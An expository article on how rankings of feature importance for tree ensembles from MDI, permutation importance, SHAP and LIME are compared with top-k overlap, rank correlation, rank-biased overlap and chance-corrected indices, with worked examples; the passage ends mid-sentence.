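# Agreement between SHAP, LIME, impurity-based and permutation feature rankings for tree ensembles: how top-k overlap is measured and what it shows

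## Tree ensembles and four ways to rank their features

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are machine-learning models that predict an outcome from a table of data, such as a patient's diagnosis from a row of measurements. The input columns are called features. Both kinds of model are tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, often several hundred. Several hundred trees are much harder to read than a single small one, so people who use these models usually summarise them with a global ranking, which orders all the features by their importance to the model over a whole dataset.

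Four methods are commonly used to rank a tree ensemble's features: mean decrease in impurity (MDI), permutation importance, SHAP and LIME. They can order the same model's features differently. To check agreement, analysts often count how many features the rankings share in their top few positions, say the top five. They often take a large overlap as a sign that the model depends on the shared features regardless of the method used to examine it. The strength of that inference depends partly on what each method computes, and the four computations differ more than the word "importance" suggests.

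### Decision trees, forests and boosting

A decision tree sends each row of data through a series of yes-or-no tests, called splits, until the row reaches an end point, called a leaf. Each split compares one feature with a threshold (is the temperature above 38 °C?), and the answer determines whether the row goes left or right. For a numerical outcome, the tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the leaf. For a classification, it predicts the share of those rows in each class. The standard algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees, 1984), grows a tree from the top down. At each node, it tries the available features and thresholds and keeps the split that most reduces impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes in a group are.

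*Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2025) defines a random forest as a set of CART trees, each fit independently to its own bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample is drawn at random from the dataset, with replacement, and has as many rows as the dataset. On average, it leaves out roughly 37% of the dataset's rows. These are the tree's out-of-bag rows, which are useful later because they weren't used to grow that tree. Most implementations also limit each split to a random subset of the features, which makes the trees more varied. The forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions.

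Gradient boosting starts from a constant guess and builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the error left by the earlier ones. If a house sold for 300,000 and the current model predicts 250,000, the next tree's target is the remaining 50,000, and the model adds only a fraction of that tree's output. The prediction is a sum over trees. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum is on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no), which affects the units of SHAP scores. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used gradient boosting libraries.

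### Mean decrease in impurity

MDI adds up how much the splits on a feature reduced impurity during training. The rationale, as *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) puts it, is that the learning algorithm chooses every split for its decrease in impurity, so by the algorithm's own standard a feature matters if it supplied large decreases. For classification the usual measure is Gini impurity, the chance that two rows drawn at random from a node, with replacement, belong to different classes. With $p_c(t)$ for the share of class $c$ at node $t$, it is

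$$G(t)=\sum_c p_c(t)\,\bigl(1-p_c(t)\bigr)$$

The MDI of feature $j$ is then

$$\mathrm{MDI}(j)=\frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{T}\;\sum_{t\in T:\,v(t)=j} p(t)\,\Delta i(t)$$

where $N_T$ is the number of trees, $v(t)$ is the feature on which node $t$ splits, $p(t)$ is the share of training rows that reach the node, and $\Delta i(t)$ is the node's impurity minus the weighted average impurity of its two children. *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests* (2016) gives this formula, which goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 paper on random forests, with mutual information as the decrease, and *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) extends the analysis to other impurity measures.

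Suppose there are eight patients, two for each combination of fever and cough, and only the two with both symptoms are ill. At the root a quarter of the patients are ill, so the Gini impurity is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. Splitting on fever gives four patients without fever, all healthy (impurity 0), and four with fever, half of them ill (impurity 0.5). The average impurity of the two groups is 0.25, so the split adds 0.125 to fever's MDI. The tree then splits the four patients with fever on cough. Both resulting groups are pure, so impurity falls by 0.5, but only half of all patients reach this node, so the split adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to cough's MDI. The tree classifies all eight patients correctly, with an MDI of 0.125 for fever and 0.25 for cough.

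Cough gets twice the importance score of the other symptom, although the prediction depends on both in exactly the same way. The difference comes from the order of the splits. Cough would have worked equally well at the root, and splitting on it first would have reversed the two scores. In a forest where half the trees start with each symptom, both scores would average 0.1875.

For numerical outcomes, variance replaces Gini impurity. For boosted trees, the equivalent is gain, which *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) defines as the total reduction of loss or impurity from all splits on a feature. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (Liu and Udell, 2020) instead describes MDI as an average decrease per split. An average can rank features differently from a total when one feature has many splits with small decreases and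 another has a few with large decreases.

MDI takes almost no extra computation, because training already produces the necessary numbers. It is also the default in most random forest software, according to *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020). However, the score is calculated from in-bag rows, which the algorithm also used to choose the splits. This reuse is one source of MDI's known bias towards features with many distinct values.

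### Permutation importance

Permutation importance starts from a finished model and a table of rows with known outcomes. The procedure in scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the guide to a widely used Python library, is to compute the model's score $s$ on the table, shuffle one column at random while leaving everything else in place, and compute the score again. After $K$ shuffles of feature $j$, with scores $s_{1,j},\dots,s_{K,j}$, the importance is the average drop:

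$$\mathrm{PI}(j)=s-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_{k,j}$$

When the score is accuracy, permutation importance is usually called mean decrease in accuracy (MDA). Here is one shuffle of the cough column for the eight patients, with the tree's predictions from the shuffled values.

| Patient | Fever | Cough | Ill | Cough, shuffled | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | ill (right) |
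| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | healthy (wrong) |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes | ill (wrong) |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no | healthy (right) |
| 5 | no | yes | no | no | healthy (right) |
| 6 | no | yes | no | yes | healthy (right) |
| 7 | no | no | no | yes | healthy (right) |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | healthy (right) |

Accuracy falls from 8/8 to 6/8, a drop of 0.25. Other shuffles give drops from 0 to 0.5, and the average over all shuffles is 0.25. Shuffling fever gives the same average, so the two symptoms tie here.

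The score's meaning depends on which rows are used. On training rows, the drop shows what the fitted model uses, including any accidental patterns it picked up from those rows. On held-out rows, which the algorithm never used, the drop shows which features matter for generalization. *Permutation Importance*, in the guide to the Python library ELI5, makes the same distinction. Breiman's original version, for random forests, needs no separate test set. It shuffles the feature within each tree's out-of-bag rows and measures the extra error there. Boosted trees have no out-of-bag rows unless the user turns on subsampling. In *Explainable AI for Malnutrition Risk Prediction from m-Health and Clinical Data*, a study of older people in long-term care, Di Martino, Delmastro and Dolciotti (2023) measured the drop on training and test rows together, so their MDA scores partly reflect what the model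 uses and partly what helps it generalize.

The choice of score also affects feature importance. In scikit-learn's example, a linear model of diabetes progression, the top feature is a blood measurement labelled s5. Its importance is 0.204 when the score is R² (the share of variance explained), 0.081 for percentage error and about 1,014 for squared error. The leading features are in the same order under all three scores, but this is not guaranteed in general, particularly for classification with one rare class.

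### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) begins with single predictions. It borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. The features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the model's output for one row and its average output. Write $v(S)$ for the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $M$ features in all, forming the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

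$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the expected output when $i$ is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. The fraction in the formula is the share of those orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Two features have only two possible orders. For a patient with both fever and cough, the tree's output is 1 (ill). With nothing known, the expected output is 0.25, the share of ill patients. Knowing either symptom alone raises it to 0.5. Fever therefore adds 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 if it comes first and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if it comes second, an average of 0.375. Cough also gets 0.375, and the two add up to 0.75, the difference between 1 and 0.25. Lundberg and colleagues use the same tree with an output of 80 in place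 of 1 and an average of 20, so each symptom gets 30 points of the 60-point difference. They also asked 34 online participants how they would divide the 60 points, and an equal split was the most common answer.

Going through every set of features is impractical because a model with 100 features has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. TreeSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and colleagues, avoids this by passing down each tree once and tracking the proportion of all sets, grouped by size, that reaches each leaf. For $M$ features and $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, this reduces the running time from the order of $TL2^M$ to the order of $TLD^2$. They report explaining an XGBoost model of 1,000 trees of depth 10, over 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. The algorithm can handle each tree separately because a forest's Shapley values are the average of those of its trees, as *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*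 (2022) shows.

Computing $v(S)$ requires a choice about how to handle the features that are not in $S$. The two versions of TreeSHAP handle them differently.

- Path-dependent TreeSHAP follows a split when its feature is known. When the feature is unknown it goes down both branches and averages them by the share of training rows that took each, as *QuadraSHAP* (2026) describes.
- Interventional TreeSHAP fills in the unknown features with values from a background dataset, runs the model on the result and averages over the background rows.

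The two versions agree for the eight patients above because fever and cough are unrelated there. They differ if three patients have both symptoms, one has only fever, one has only cough and three have neither, with the same tree and the same rule for who is ill. For a patient with both symptoms, the interventional version gives each symptom 0.3125, while the path-dependent version gives fever 0.4375 and cough 0.1875. When only fever is known, the path-dependent version gets an average prediction of 0.75, because three quarters of the fever patients cough. When only cough is known, it weights the two sides of the fever split equally and gets 0.5, even though three of the four coughing patients have a fever. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces this "path dependency problem" to an implicit assumption that the splitting variables are independent of the others.

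A tree that split on cough first would make the same predictions, but the two path-dependent values would be swapped. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) makes the general point that interventional values depend only on the model's input-output function and the background data, while path-dependent values come from a game that depends on the particular trained trees. As *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) explains, both algorithms are exact only in the sense that each computes Shapley values without error for its own approximation of $v(S)$.

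Users can easily overlook which version they are getting. Since version 0.47 of the SHAP package, the default is interventional if the user supplies background data and path-dependent otherwise. The package's documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 random background rows. Readers of a study may be unable to tell which version produced a SHAP ranking unless the setting is reported.

To get from single predictions to a global ranking, the usual step is to take absolute values and average them over the $n$ rows of a dataset:

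$$\mathrm{SHAP}(j)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j(r)\bigr|$$

In the original table of eight patients, fever's values are 0.375 for those with both symptoms, 0.125 for those with fever only, −0.375 for those with cough only and −0.125 for those with neither. Averaging the absolute values gives fever a score of 0.25, the same as cough, whereas the signed values would cancel to zero.

This average is a convention. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), including SHAP's co-inventor Scott Lundberg, call rankings based on it "makeshift" in *Summarize with Caution*. A feature that shifts 1% of predictions by 10 units gets the same average as one that shifts every prediction by 0.1. All ten machine-learning developers the researchers interviewed in a preliminary study used the mean-absolute ranking somewhere in their work, and some volunteered that it undervalues rare features with large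 effects.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also explains one prediction at a time, but it uses only the model's outputs, so it works for any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The procedure for a row $x$ is as follows.

1. Generate many altered copies of $x$, and record for each copy $z$ a simplified version $z'$, a string of ones and zeros. For text, a one means that a word is still present. For tables, it typically means that the feature still falls in the same range as in $x$.
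2. Run the model $f$ on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to $x$, with $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ the kernel width.
4. Fit a simple linear model $g$ to the outputs by minimising

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. The coefficients of $g$ are the LIME weights. Ribeiro and colleagues fixed the number of features in advance and chose them with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. By default the LIME software fits a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero without removing them, according to *BayLIME* (2020).

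The patient with fever and cough has only four possible copies, so we can use all of them instead of sampling. Suppose the unaltered copy has a weight of 1, and the weight halves with each changed symptom. A weighted least-squares fit with no penalty then gives both symptoms a coefficient of 2/3. With equal weights, both coefficients would be 1/2. The kernel width, which the user or the software picks, therefore affects the answer even in this simple case.

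A global LIME ranking, in the sense that matters for top-k comparisons, orders features by the mean absolute weight over many rows:

$$\mathrm{LIME}(j)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\bigl|w_j(r)\bigr|$$

Di Martino and colleagues computed it this way but noted that LIME works better locally. With the halving weights, fever and cough both score 0.5 over the eight patients.

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to explain individual predictions, not to rank features across a whole model. They warned that features important overall may be unimportant near a given row, and vice versa. They did define a global importance score, the square root of the summed absolute weights, but used it to select a varied handful of predictions for a person to inspect. Liu and Udell list LIME as a local method only, and argue that its explanations are not additive and cannot be combined into a global importance score.

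The study they cite supports a narrower claim. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) tested two neural networks that classify text. They deleted words from each document in order of global importance and measured how far the predicted probability fell. Under the square-root score, the first deletions lowered the probability no more than random deletions did. A plain average of absolute weights over the documents in which a word occurs did clearly better. The likely reason is that common words such as "the" accumulate a large sum from many tiny weights. A table of patients does not have this problem, because every feature is present in every row. As long as LIME gives each feature a weight in each row, the square-root score and the mean rank the features in the same order. The experiment therefore seems to provide little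 evidence for or against averaging LIME weights for tree ensembles on tabular data. *NormLime* (2019) proposes another average, with normalised weights, for neural networks.

### From scores to ranks

The table below sets the computations side by side. "Labels" are the true outcomes, and the last column concerns randomness after training has finished.

| Score | Computed from | Unit | Uses labels? | Random sampling? |
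|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDI | Splits and training rows | Impurity, or training loss for boosting | Yes | No |
| Permutation importance | Model score before and after shuffling | The chosen score, e.g. accuracy | Yes | Yes, the shuffles |
| SHAP, path-dependent | Tree structure and training-row counts | Model output | No | No |
| SHAP, interventional | Model outputs with background values filled in | Model output | No | Only in choosing background rows |
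| LIME | Model outputs on altered copies | Model output per simplified feature | No | Yes, the altered copies |

The entries for SHAP assume that the user is explaining the model's output, as is usual. The package can also explain the loss, which requires labels. The model's output can be a probability or log-odds. Di Martino and colleagues explained probabilities for their random forests and log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM, so a feature's SHAP scores for the random forests were on a different scale from its scores for the other two models.

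For the single tree and eight patients, cough scores 0.25 by MDI, permutation importance and SHAP, and 0.5 by LIME. The three equal scores are a coincidence, because MDI measures a reduction in Gini impurity, permutation importance a loss of accuracy, and SHAP an average shift in predicted probability. The LIME score does not mean that cough is twice as important under that method, since fever also scores 0.5 there. Rescaling each set of scores to add up to one would remove the units, but a share of impurity reduction would still be a different quantity from a share of lost accuracy. Ranks are comparable because they keep only the order within each method, but they discard the size of the gaps. In this example, fever and cough tie under permutation importance, SHAP and LIME, and a ranking must still place one above the other.

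## How exact and non-exact matches are counted

An analyst can compare two rankings of the same features by taking the first $k$ places of each and counting the matches between the two top-k lists. Di Martino and colleagues reported two such counts for their malnutrition models. An exact match is a feature that holds the same position in both lists. A non-exact match is a feature that appears in both lists at any position, so the non-exact count includes every exact match.

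Write $A_k$ and $B_k$ for the sets of features in the two lists, and $r_A(j)$ and $r_B(j)$ for the positions of feature $j$. The numbers of non-exact and exact matches are

$$N_k=|A_k\cap B_k|,\qquad E_k=\bigl|\{\,j\in A_k\cap B_k:\ r_A(j)=r_B(j)\,\}\bigr|$$

Dividing $N_k$ and $E_k$ by $k$ gives fractions between 0 and 1. $N_k/k$ is the "feature agreement" and $E_k/k$ is the "rank agreement" that Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) defined in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They used these measures to compare explanations of single predictions, but the formulas require only two ordered lists, so they also work for global rankings.

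One of the XGBoost models in the malnutrition study used 14 features, including body measurements, clinical records and diet. The table shows the top five features under SHAP and MDI, with the counts for each cut-off. BMI is body mass index, and MMSE is the score on the Mini Mental State Examination, a test of cognitive ability.

| $k$ | SHAP | MDI | Non-exact | Exact | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
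|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BMI | Physical activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Physical activity | Sex | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | Age | BMI | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 4 | MMSE | MMSE | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Sex | Age | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

At $k=5$ the SHAP and MDI lists contain the same five features, but only MMSE has the same rank in both. Going from $k=4$ to $k=5$ adds two non-exact matches, because the fifth SHAP feature, sex, was already in the MDI list, and the fifth MDI feature, age, was already in the SHAP list.

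### One inserted feature can remove every exact match

Suppose one method ranks five features a, b, c, d, e and another ranks them x, a, b, c, d. Inserting x at the top of the first list moves every other feature down one place and pushes e off the end. The two lists share four of five features, in the same order, but have no exact matches.

A LightGBM model from the same study, trained without the body measurements, comes close to this. Its MDI ranking is MMSE, age, vegetable intake, sex and therapy (the number of drug treatments), and its LIME ranking is comorbidities (the number of chronic illnesses), MMSE, age, vegetable intake and therapy. The two top-four lists share three features in the same order but have no exact matches, because comorbidities moves each shared feature down one place in the LIME list. Therapy is an exact match in fifth place only because sex is missing from the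 LIME list, which cancels that shift.

Di Martino and colleagues had another reason for reporting the non-exact count. Neighbouring features usually had similar importance scores, so they took a high non-exact count as a sign that a model relies mainly on the same predictors even when their order differs. Similar scores readily explain why two neighbouring features swap places, but they less easily explain the XGBoost pair, where sex ranks fifth under SHAP and second under MDI. The scores would have to be similar across most of the list.

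### The Jaccard index

Many studies report the Jaccard index instead, which is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists combined. Two lists of $k$ features with $m$ in common contain $2k-m$ distinct features, so

$$J=\frac{m}{2k-m}$$

Two top-three lists that share two features therefore score 0.5, not 0.67. Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues used this index under the name "top-k overlap" in *The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers*, a study of models that predict software defects. In their worked example, two top-three lists share one of five distinct features, so the overlap is 1/5 = 0.2, while feature agreement would be 0.33. They called values up to 0.25 negligible, up to 0.5 small, up to 0.75 medium and anything higher large. Two lists of exactly three features can score only 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1,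 so sharing two features counts as "small" overlap, sharing all three counts as "large", and "medium" can't occur.

For a fixed $k$, the Jaccard index and feature agreement can each be calculated from the other. Comparing values between studies can be misleading if the studies use different measures or list lengths. A value of 0.67 means two of three features are shared if it is feature agreement on top-three lists, but four of five if it is a Jaccard index on top-five lists.

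### Measures that take account of order

Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) pointed out in *Comparing Top k Lists* that set overlap isn't enough on its own, because it would count two top-ten lists in exactly opposite orders as very close. Kendall's tau and Spearman's correlation are the usual measures of order.

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of features. With $C$ pairs in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, and no ties,

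$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The five features in the XGBoost example form ten pairs. SHAP and MDI order five pairs the same way ($C = 5$) and five the opposite way ($D = 5$), so tau is 0. Krishna and colleagues also define "pairwise rank agreement" as $C/(C+D)$, which is 0.5 here.

Spearman's correlation uses the difference $d_j$ between each feature's two positions. For $n$ features without ties,

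$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank differences are 2 for BMI, 1 for physical activity, 2 for age, 0 for MMSE and 3 for sex. Their squares add up to 18, so $\rho=1-108/120=0.1$. Squaring gives more weight to larger differences, so sex alone accounts for half of the 18.

So feature agreement is perfect for this pair, but the two lists order the five features in essentially unrelated ways. The match counts do not determine the order. Five non-exact matches and one exact match can occur with a tau of −1, when one list is the reverse of the other and only the middle feature keeps its rank, or with a tau of 0.6, when two separate pairs of neighbours are swapped. With only five features, though, a single swap of neighbours changes tau by 0.2, so small differences in tau mean little.

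Both correlations require the two rankings to contain the same features, but top-k lists often contain different ones. One option is to use only the shared features. For the LightGBM pair, this gives a correlation of 1 on both measures, even though LIME's top feature is missing from the MDI list.

Fagin and colleagues instead treat every feature in a top-k list as ranked above every feature outside it, and count the pairs of features that the two lists put in opposite orders. If both features are in one list and neither is in the other, their order in the second list is unknown, and the pair adds a penalty between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. The LightGBM lists contain six distinct features and so 15 pairs. Six pairs conflict, and five of those involve comorbidities. Spearman's footrule adds up the differences in position, and in their experiments Fagin and colleagues place missing features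 at position $k+1$. This gives a distance of 10 between the LightGBM lists and 8 between the XGBoost lists, compared with 30 for two lists of five with no features in common.

Another option is to calculate tau over all the features. The XGBoost model's 14 features form 91 pairs, of which only ten lie within the top five. Given the two top fives above, tau over the full rankings could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.89, depending on how the methods order the nine features outside each top five. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) avoids this problem by using only top-k measures: Jaccard, a top-k version of Kendall's tau, and average overlap. Average overlap is the mean of the feature agreement at every cut-off from 1 to $k$. It is 0.58 for the XGBoost pair.

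Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a weighted version of the same idea. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced it in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* to compare lists that share only some items, such as results from different search engines. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{N_d}{d}$$

where $N_d/d$ is the feature agreement at depth $d$. The parameter $p$, between 0 and 1, describes an imaginary reader who works down both lists and goes on to the next place with probability $p$. Such a reader looks at $1/(1-p)$ places on average, so $p=0.8$ corresponds to five places and $p=0.9$ to ten. When only the first $k$ places are known, the usual score assumes that the agreement at depth $k$ continues below it.

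The XGBoost pair scores 0.32 with $p=0.5$, 0.65 with $p=0.8$ and 0.81 with $p=0.9$. A small $p$ gives a low score because the two methods disagree about the top feature. An RBO value is therefore hard to interpret without its $p$. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared repeated SHAP runs in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* and set $p=1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of features. They describe RBO as a finer-grained version of rank agreement, but it never uses exact matches, so a list shifted by one place can still score well.

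The table compares the measures on the two pairs of top-five lists.

| Measure | XGBoost, SHAP and MDI | LightGBM, MDI and LIME | Rises with | Ignores or discounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 1.00 | 0.80 | Shared features | Order |
| Rank agreement | 0.20 | 0.20 | Identical positions | How far the other features moved |
| Jaccard index | 1.00 | 0.67 | Shared features | Order |
| Kendall's tau, shared features | 0.00 | 1.00 | Pairs in the same order | Features in only one list |
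| Spearman's correlation, shared features | 0.10 | 1.00 | Small differences in position | Features in only one list |
| RBO, $p=0.8$ | 0.65 | 0.57 | Shared features near the top | Differences low in the lists |

Feature agreement, Jaccard and RBO are higher for the XGBoost pair, but the two correlations are much higher for the LightGBM pair. Rank agreement doesn't distinguish the two pairs. The number of shared features is the most direct evidence of whether a model relies on the same features under both methods. Tau for the shared features, reported alongside that number, would tell readers more about the order than the number of exact matches does.

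### Choices that change the count

The number of exact or non-exact matches can't fall as $k$ grows, but the fractions can. For the XGBoost pair, rank agreement drops from 0.25 to 0.20 between $k=4$ and $k=5$, while feature agreement rises from 0.75 to 1. At $k=14$ feature agreement would be 1 for any two methods, and even random rankings overlap more as $k$ grows. Di Martino and colleagues reported results for $k$ = 1, 3 and 5, and reporting several values makes it harder to pick a flattering cut-off. The three results aren't independent evidence, though, because the top five contains the top three.

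**Ties.** Fever and cough, the two symptoms in the example of eight patients, tie under both SHAP and permutation importance. If the software keeps tied features in column order, both rankings put fever first, so both positions match exactly. Breaking the ties at random gives one exact match on average. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) showed the same effect with search results. Sorting tied documents by their ID inflated the similarity because it put them in the same order in both lists. For feature rankings, the risk is greatest when $k$ is large enough to include features that the trees never use, which all score zero under several methods.

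One of the remedies that Corsi and Urbano develop is to average over all possible ways of breaking the ties. If a group of features ties for places $t$ to $b$ and the cut-off falls inside the group, each member belongs to the top-k list with weight

$$\frac{k-t+1}{b-t+1}$$

Two features tied for fifth and sixth place would each have a weight of 1/2 in a top-five list. Multiplying each feature's weights in the two lists and adding up the products gives the expected number of non-exact matches. Kendall's tau has a standard correction, tau-b, which adjusts for the tied pairs in each ranking.

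Researchers must decide how close two features' scores have to be to count as tied. Rajbahadur and colleagues trained each model 100 times on resampled data and used a statistical test, Scott-Knott ESD, to turn the 100 sets of scores into ranks. The test can give several features the same rank, so the top three ranks may contain more than three features. *Top-$k$ Feature Importance Ranking* (2025), which proposes a method for estimating the leading ranks correctly, assumes that the top $k$ contains no ties.

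Krishna and colleagues choose the top features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. Their stricter versions of feature agreement and rank agreement, called sign agreement and signed rank agreement, also require the feature to push the prediction in the same direction in both explanations. These versions suit SHAP and LIME explanations of single predictions, but they can't be applied to MDI or permutation importance, which don't show the direction of a feature's effect. A negative permutation score means that shuffling the feature improved the model's performance, usually by chance. Permutation scores should keep their signs, because taking absolute values would rank a feature with a score of −0.03 above one with 0.02.

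**One-hot columns.** Many models can't use a categorical variable such as sex directly, so analysts replace it with one-hot columns, one column of zeros and ones for each category. Sex then counts as two matches if both lists contain "female" and "male", but as none if one list contains only "female" and the other only "male". Di Martino and colleagues one-hot encoded sex, and they list it once in their top-five tables but show its categories separately in their SHAP plots.

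Merging the columns before ranking avoids the problem, but the result depends on how the analyst merges them. Suppose the "female" column has a SHAP value of 0.10 for one person and the "male" column has −0.04. Taking the absolute value of their sum gives 0.06, while adding their absolute values gives 0.14. The first method measures the joint effect, which is usually what matters for a single underlying variable. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) also scores a group by the average absolute size of its members' joint contribution. In a simulation with two features whose signals conflict, this score fell to zero as the correlation between them approached one.

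**Correlated features.** Two methods may pick different members of a group of features that carry nearly the same information. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) handle this in *MCIR* by reporting a group-level Jaccard index beside the exact one. With $g(j)$ for the correlation group that contains feature $j$, the index is

$$\mathrm{GJ}_k=\frac{\bigl|\{g(j):j\in A_k\}\cap\{g(j):j\in B_k\}\bigr|}{\bigl|\{g(j):j\in A_k\}\cup\{g(j):j\in B_k\}\bigr|}$$

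They group features whose correlation is at least 0.85 in absolute value, and check how the results change with thresholds down to 0.60.

The correlation threshold can change the index even for short lists. The XGBoost model's permutation ranking has the same first four features as its SHAP ranking, but fat mass index is fifth instead of sex. The exact Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67. BMI and fat mass index have a correlation of 0.81, so a threshold of 0.85 leaves them in separate groups and the group-level index is also 0.67. A threshold of 0.80 puts them in one group. If no other features in the lists are that strongly correlated, the permutation list then covers four of the SHAP list's five groups and no others, and the index rises to 0.8.

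Grouping can also lower the score. If two top-three lists share BMI and fat mass index but differ in the third feature, the exact index is 0.5. Merging BMI and fat mass index into one group lowers it to 0.33, because the lists then share one group out of three. *MCIR* applies the groups after ranking single features, while *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) scores groups from the start, on the grounds that splitting importance among near-duplicates can hide a signal or count it twice.

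A high group-level index means that both lists include features from the same clusters of correlated features. The model may still rely on some members of a cluster more than others. For example, its trees may split often on BMI and rarely on fat mass index.

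## How much overlap arises by chance

Two unrelated rankings of the same features will usually share some of their top five because the number of features is limited. The average number they share is the chance overlap, which depends on the list length, $k$, and the total number of features, $p$. In this section, $p$ does not refer to the RBO parameter.

### Two random rankings

Take the first top-k list as given and draw the second at random. There are $\binom{p}{k}$ equally likely sets of $k$ features. A set that shares exactly $m$ features with the first list contains $m$ of that list's $k$ features and $k-m$ of the $p-k$ others, so

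$$P(N_k=m)=\frac{\binom{k}{m}\binom{p-k}{k-m}}{\binom{p}{k}}$$

If two top-$k$ lists are drawn independently at random from $p$ features, the number of features they share follows a hypergeometric distribution. Each feature in the first list has a probability of $k/p$ of also being in the second, so the lists share $k\times k/p=k^2/p$ features on average, regardless of position. Each feature in the first list has a probability of $1/p$ of being in the same position in the second, so the average number of exact matches is $k/p$.

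The table counts the possible second lists for $k=5$, with 10 features and with 14, the number in the malnutrition study's XGBoost model.

| Shared features | Sets, $p=10$ | Sets, $p=14$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 126 |
| 1 | 25 | 630 |
| 2 | 100 | 840 |
| 3 | 100 | 360 |
| 4 | 25 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 252 | 2,002 |

Two random rankings of 10 features share at least three of their top five in 126 of 252 cases, or 50%. With 14 features, the figure is 406 of 2,002, or 20%. The probability of sharing at least two of the top three is 18% with 10 features and 9% with 14.

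Exact matches are rarer. With 14 features and $k=5$, two random lists have 0.36 exact matches on average and a 31% chance of at least one. If two lists share $m$ features, random order within the lists gives $m/k$ exact matches on average. For the XGBoost model, SHAP and MDI had the same top five features and one exact match, which is the average for random order. All the evidence that they agree is therefore in the non-exact count.

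Overlap also has a minimum when $2k$ is greater than $p$. Two lists of $k$ features fill $2k$ places, so at least $2k-p$ features must be in both. The COMPAS data on criminal defendants, which Krishna and colleagues used with $k=5$, have only seven features, so any two top-five lists share at least three, and feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. Random rankings would average 25/7 ≈ 3.57 shared features, a feature agreement of 0.71.

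For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, they found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for their other measures. Random rankings would produce a similar pattern, with averages of 0.71 for feature agreement, 0.5 for pairwise rank agreement, 0.14 for rank agreement and 0 for rank correlation. But chance doesn't explain their finding that rank agreement falls as $k$ grows, because random rankings would average $1/p$ on that measure at every $k$.

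### Correcting for chance

The usual correction subtracts the chance overlap from the observed overlap and divides by the largest possible excess. Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, did this to compare repeated runs of an algorithm that picks features one at a time. In the notation used here, the index is

$$I=\frac{m-k^2/p}{k-k^2/p}=\frac{mp-k^2}{k(p-k)}$$

The chance-corrected index is 1 for identical sets, averages 0 for random sets, and is negative when the overlap is below chance. If two top-five lists from 14 features share four features, the expected chance overlap is 5²/14 = 1.79. The index is then (4 − 1.79)/(5 − 1.79) = 0.69, compared with a feature agreement of 4/5 = 0.80.

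Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, generalised the index to any number of lists, including lists of different lengths. Their measure starts from how consistently each feature is in or out of the lists. If a share $f_j$ of the $M$ lists contains feature $j$, and $\bar k$ is the average list length, then

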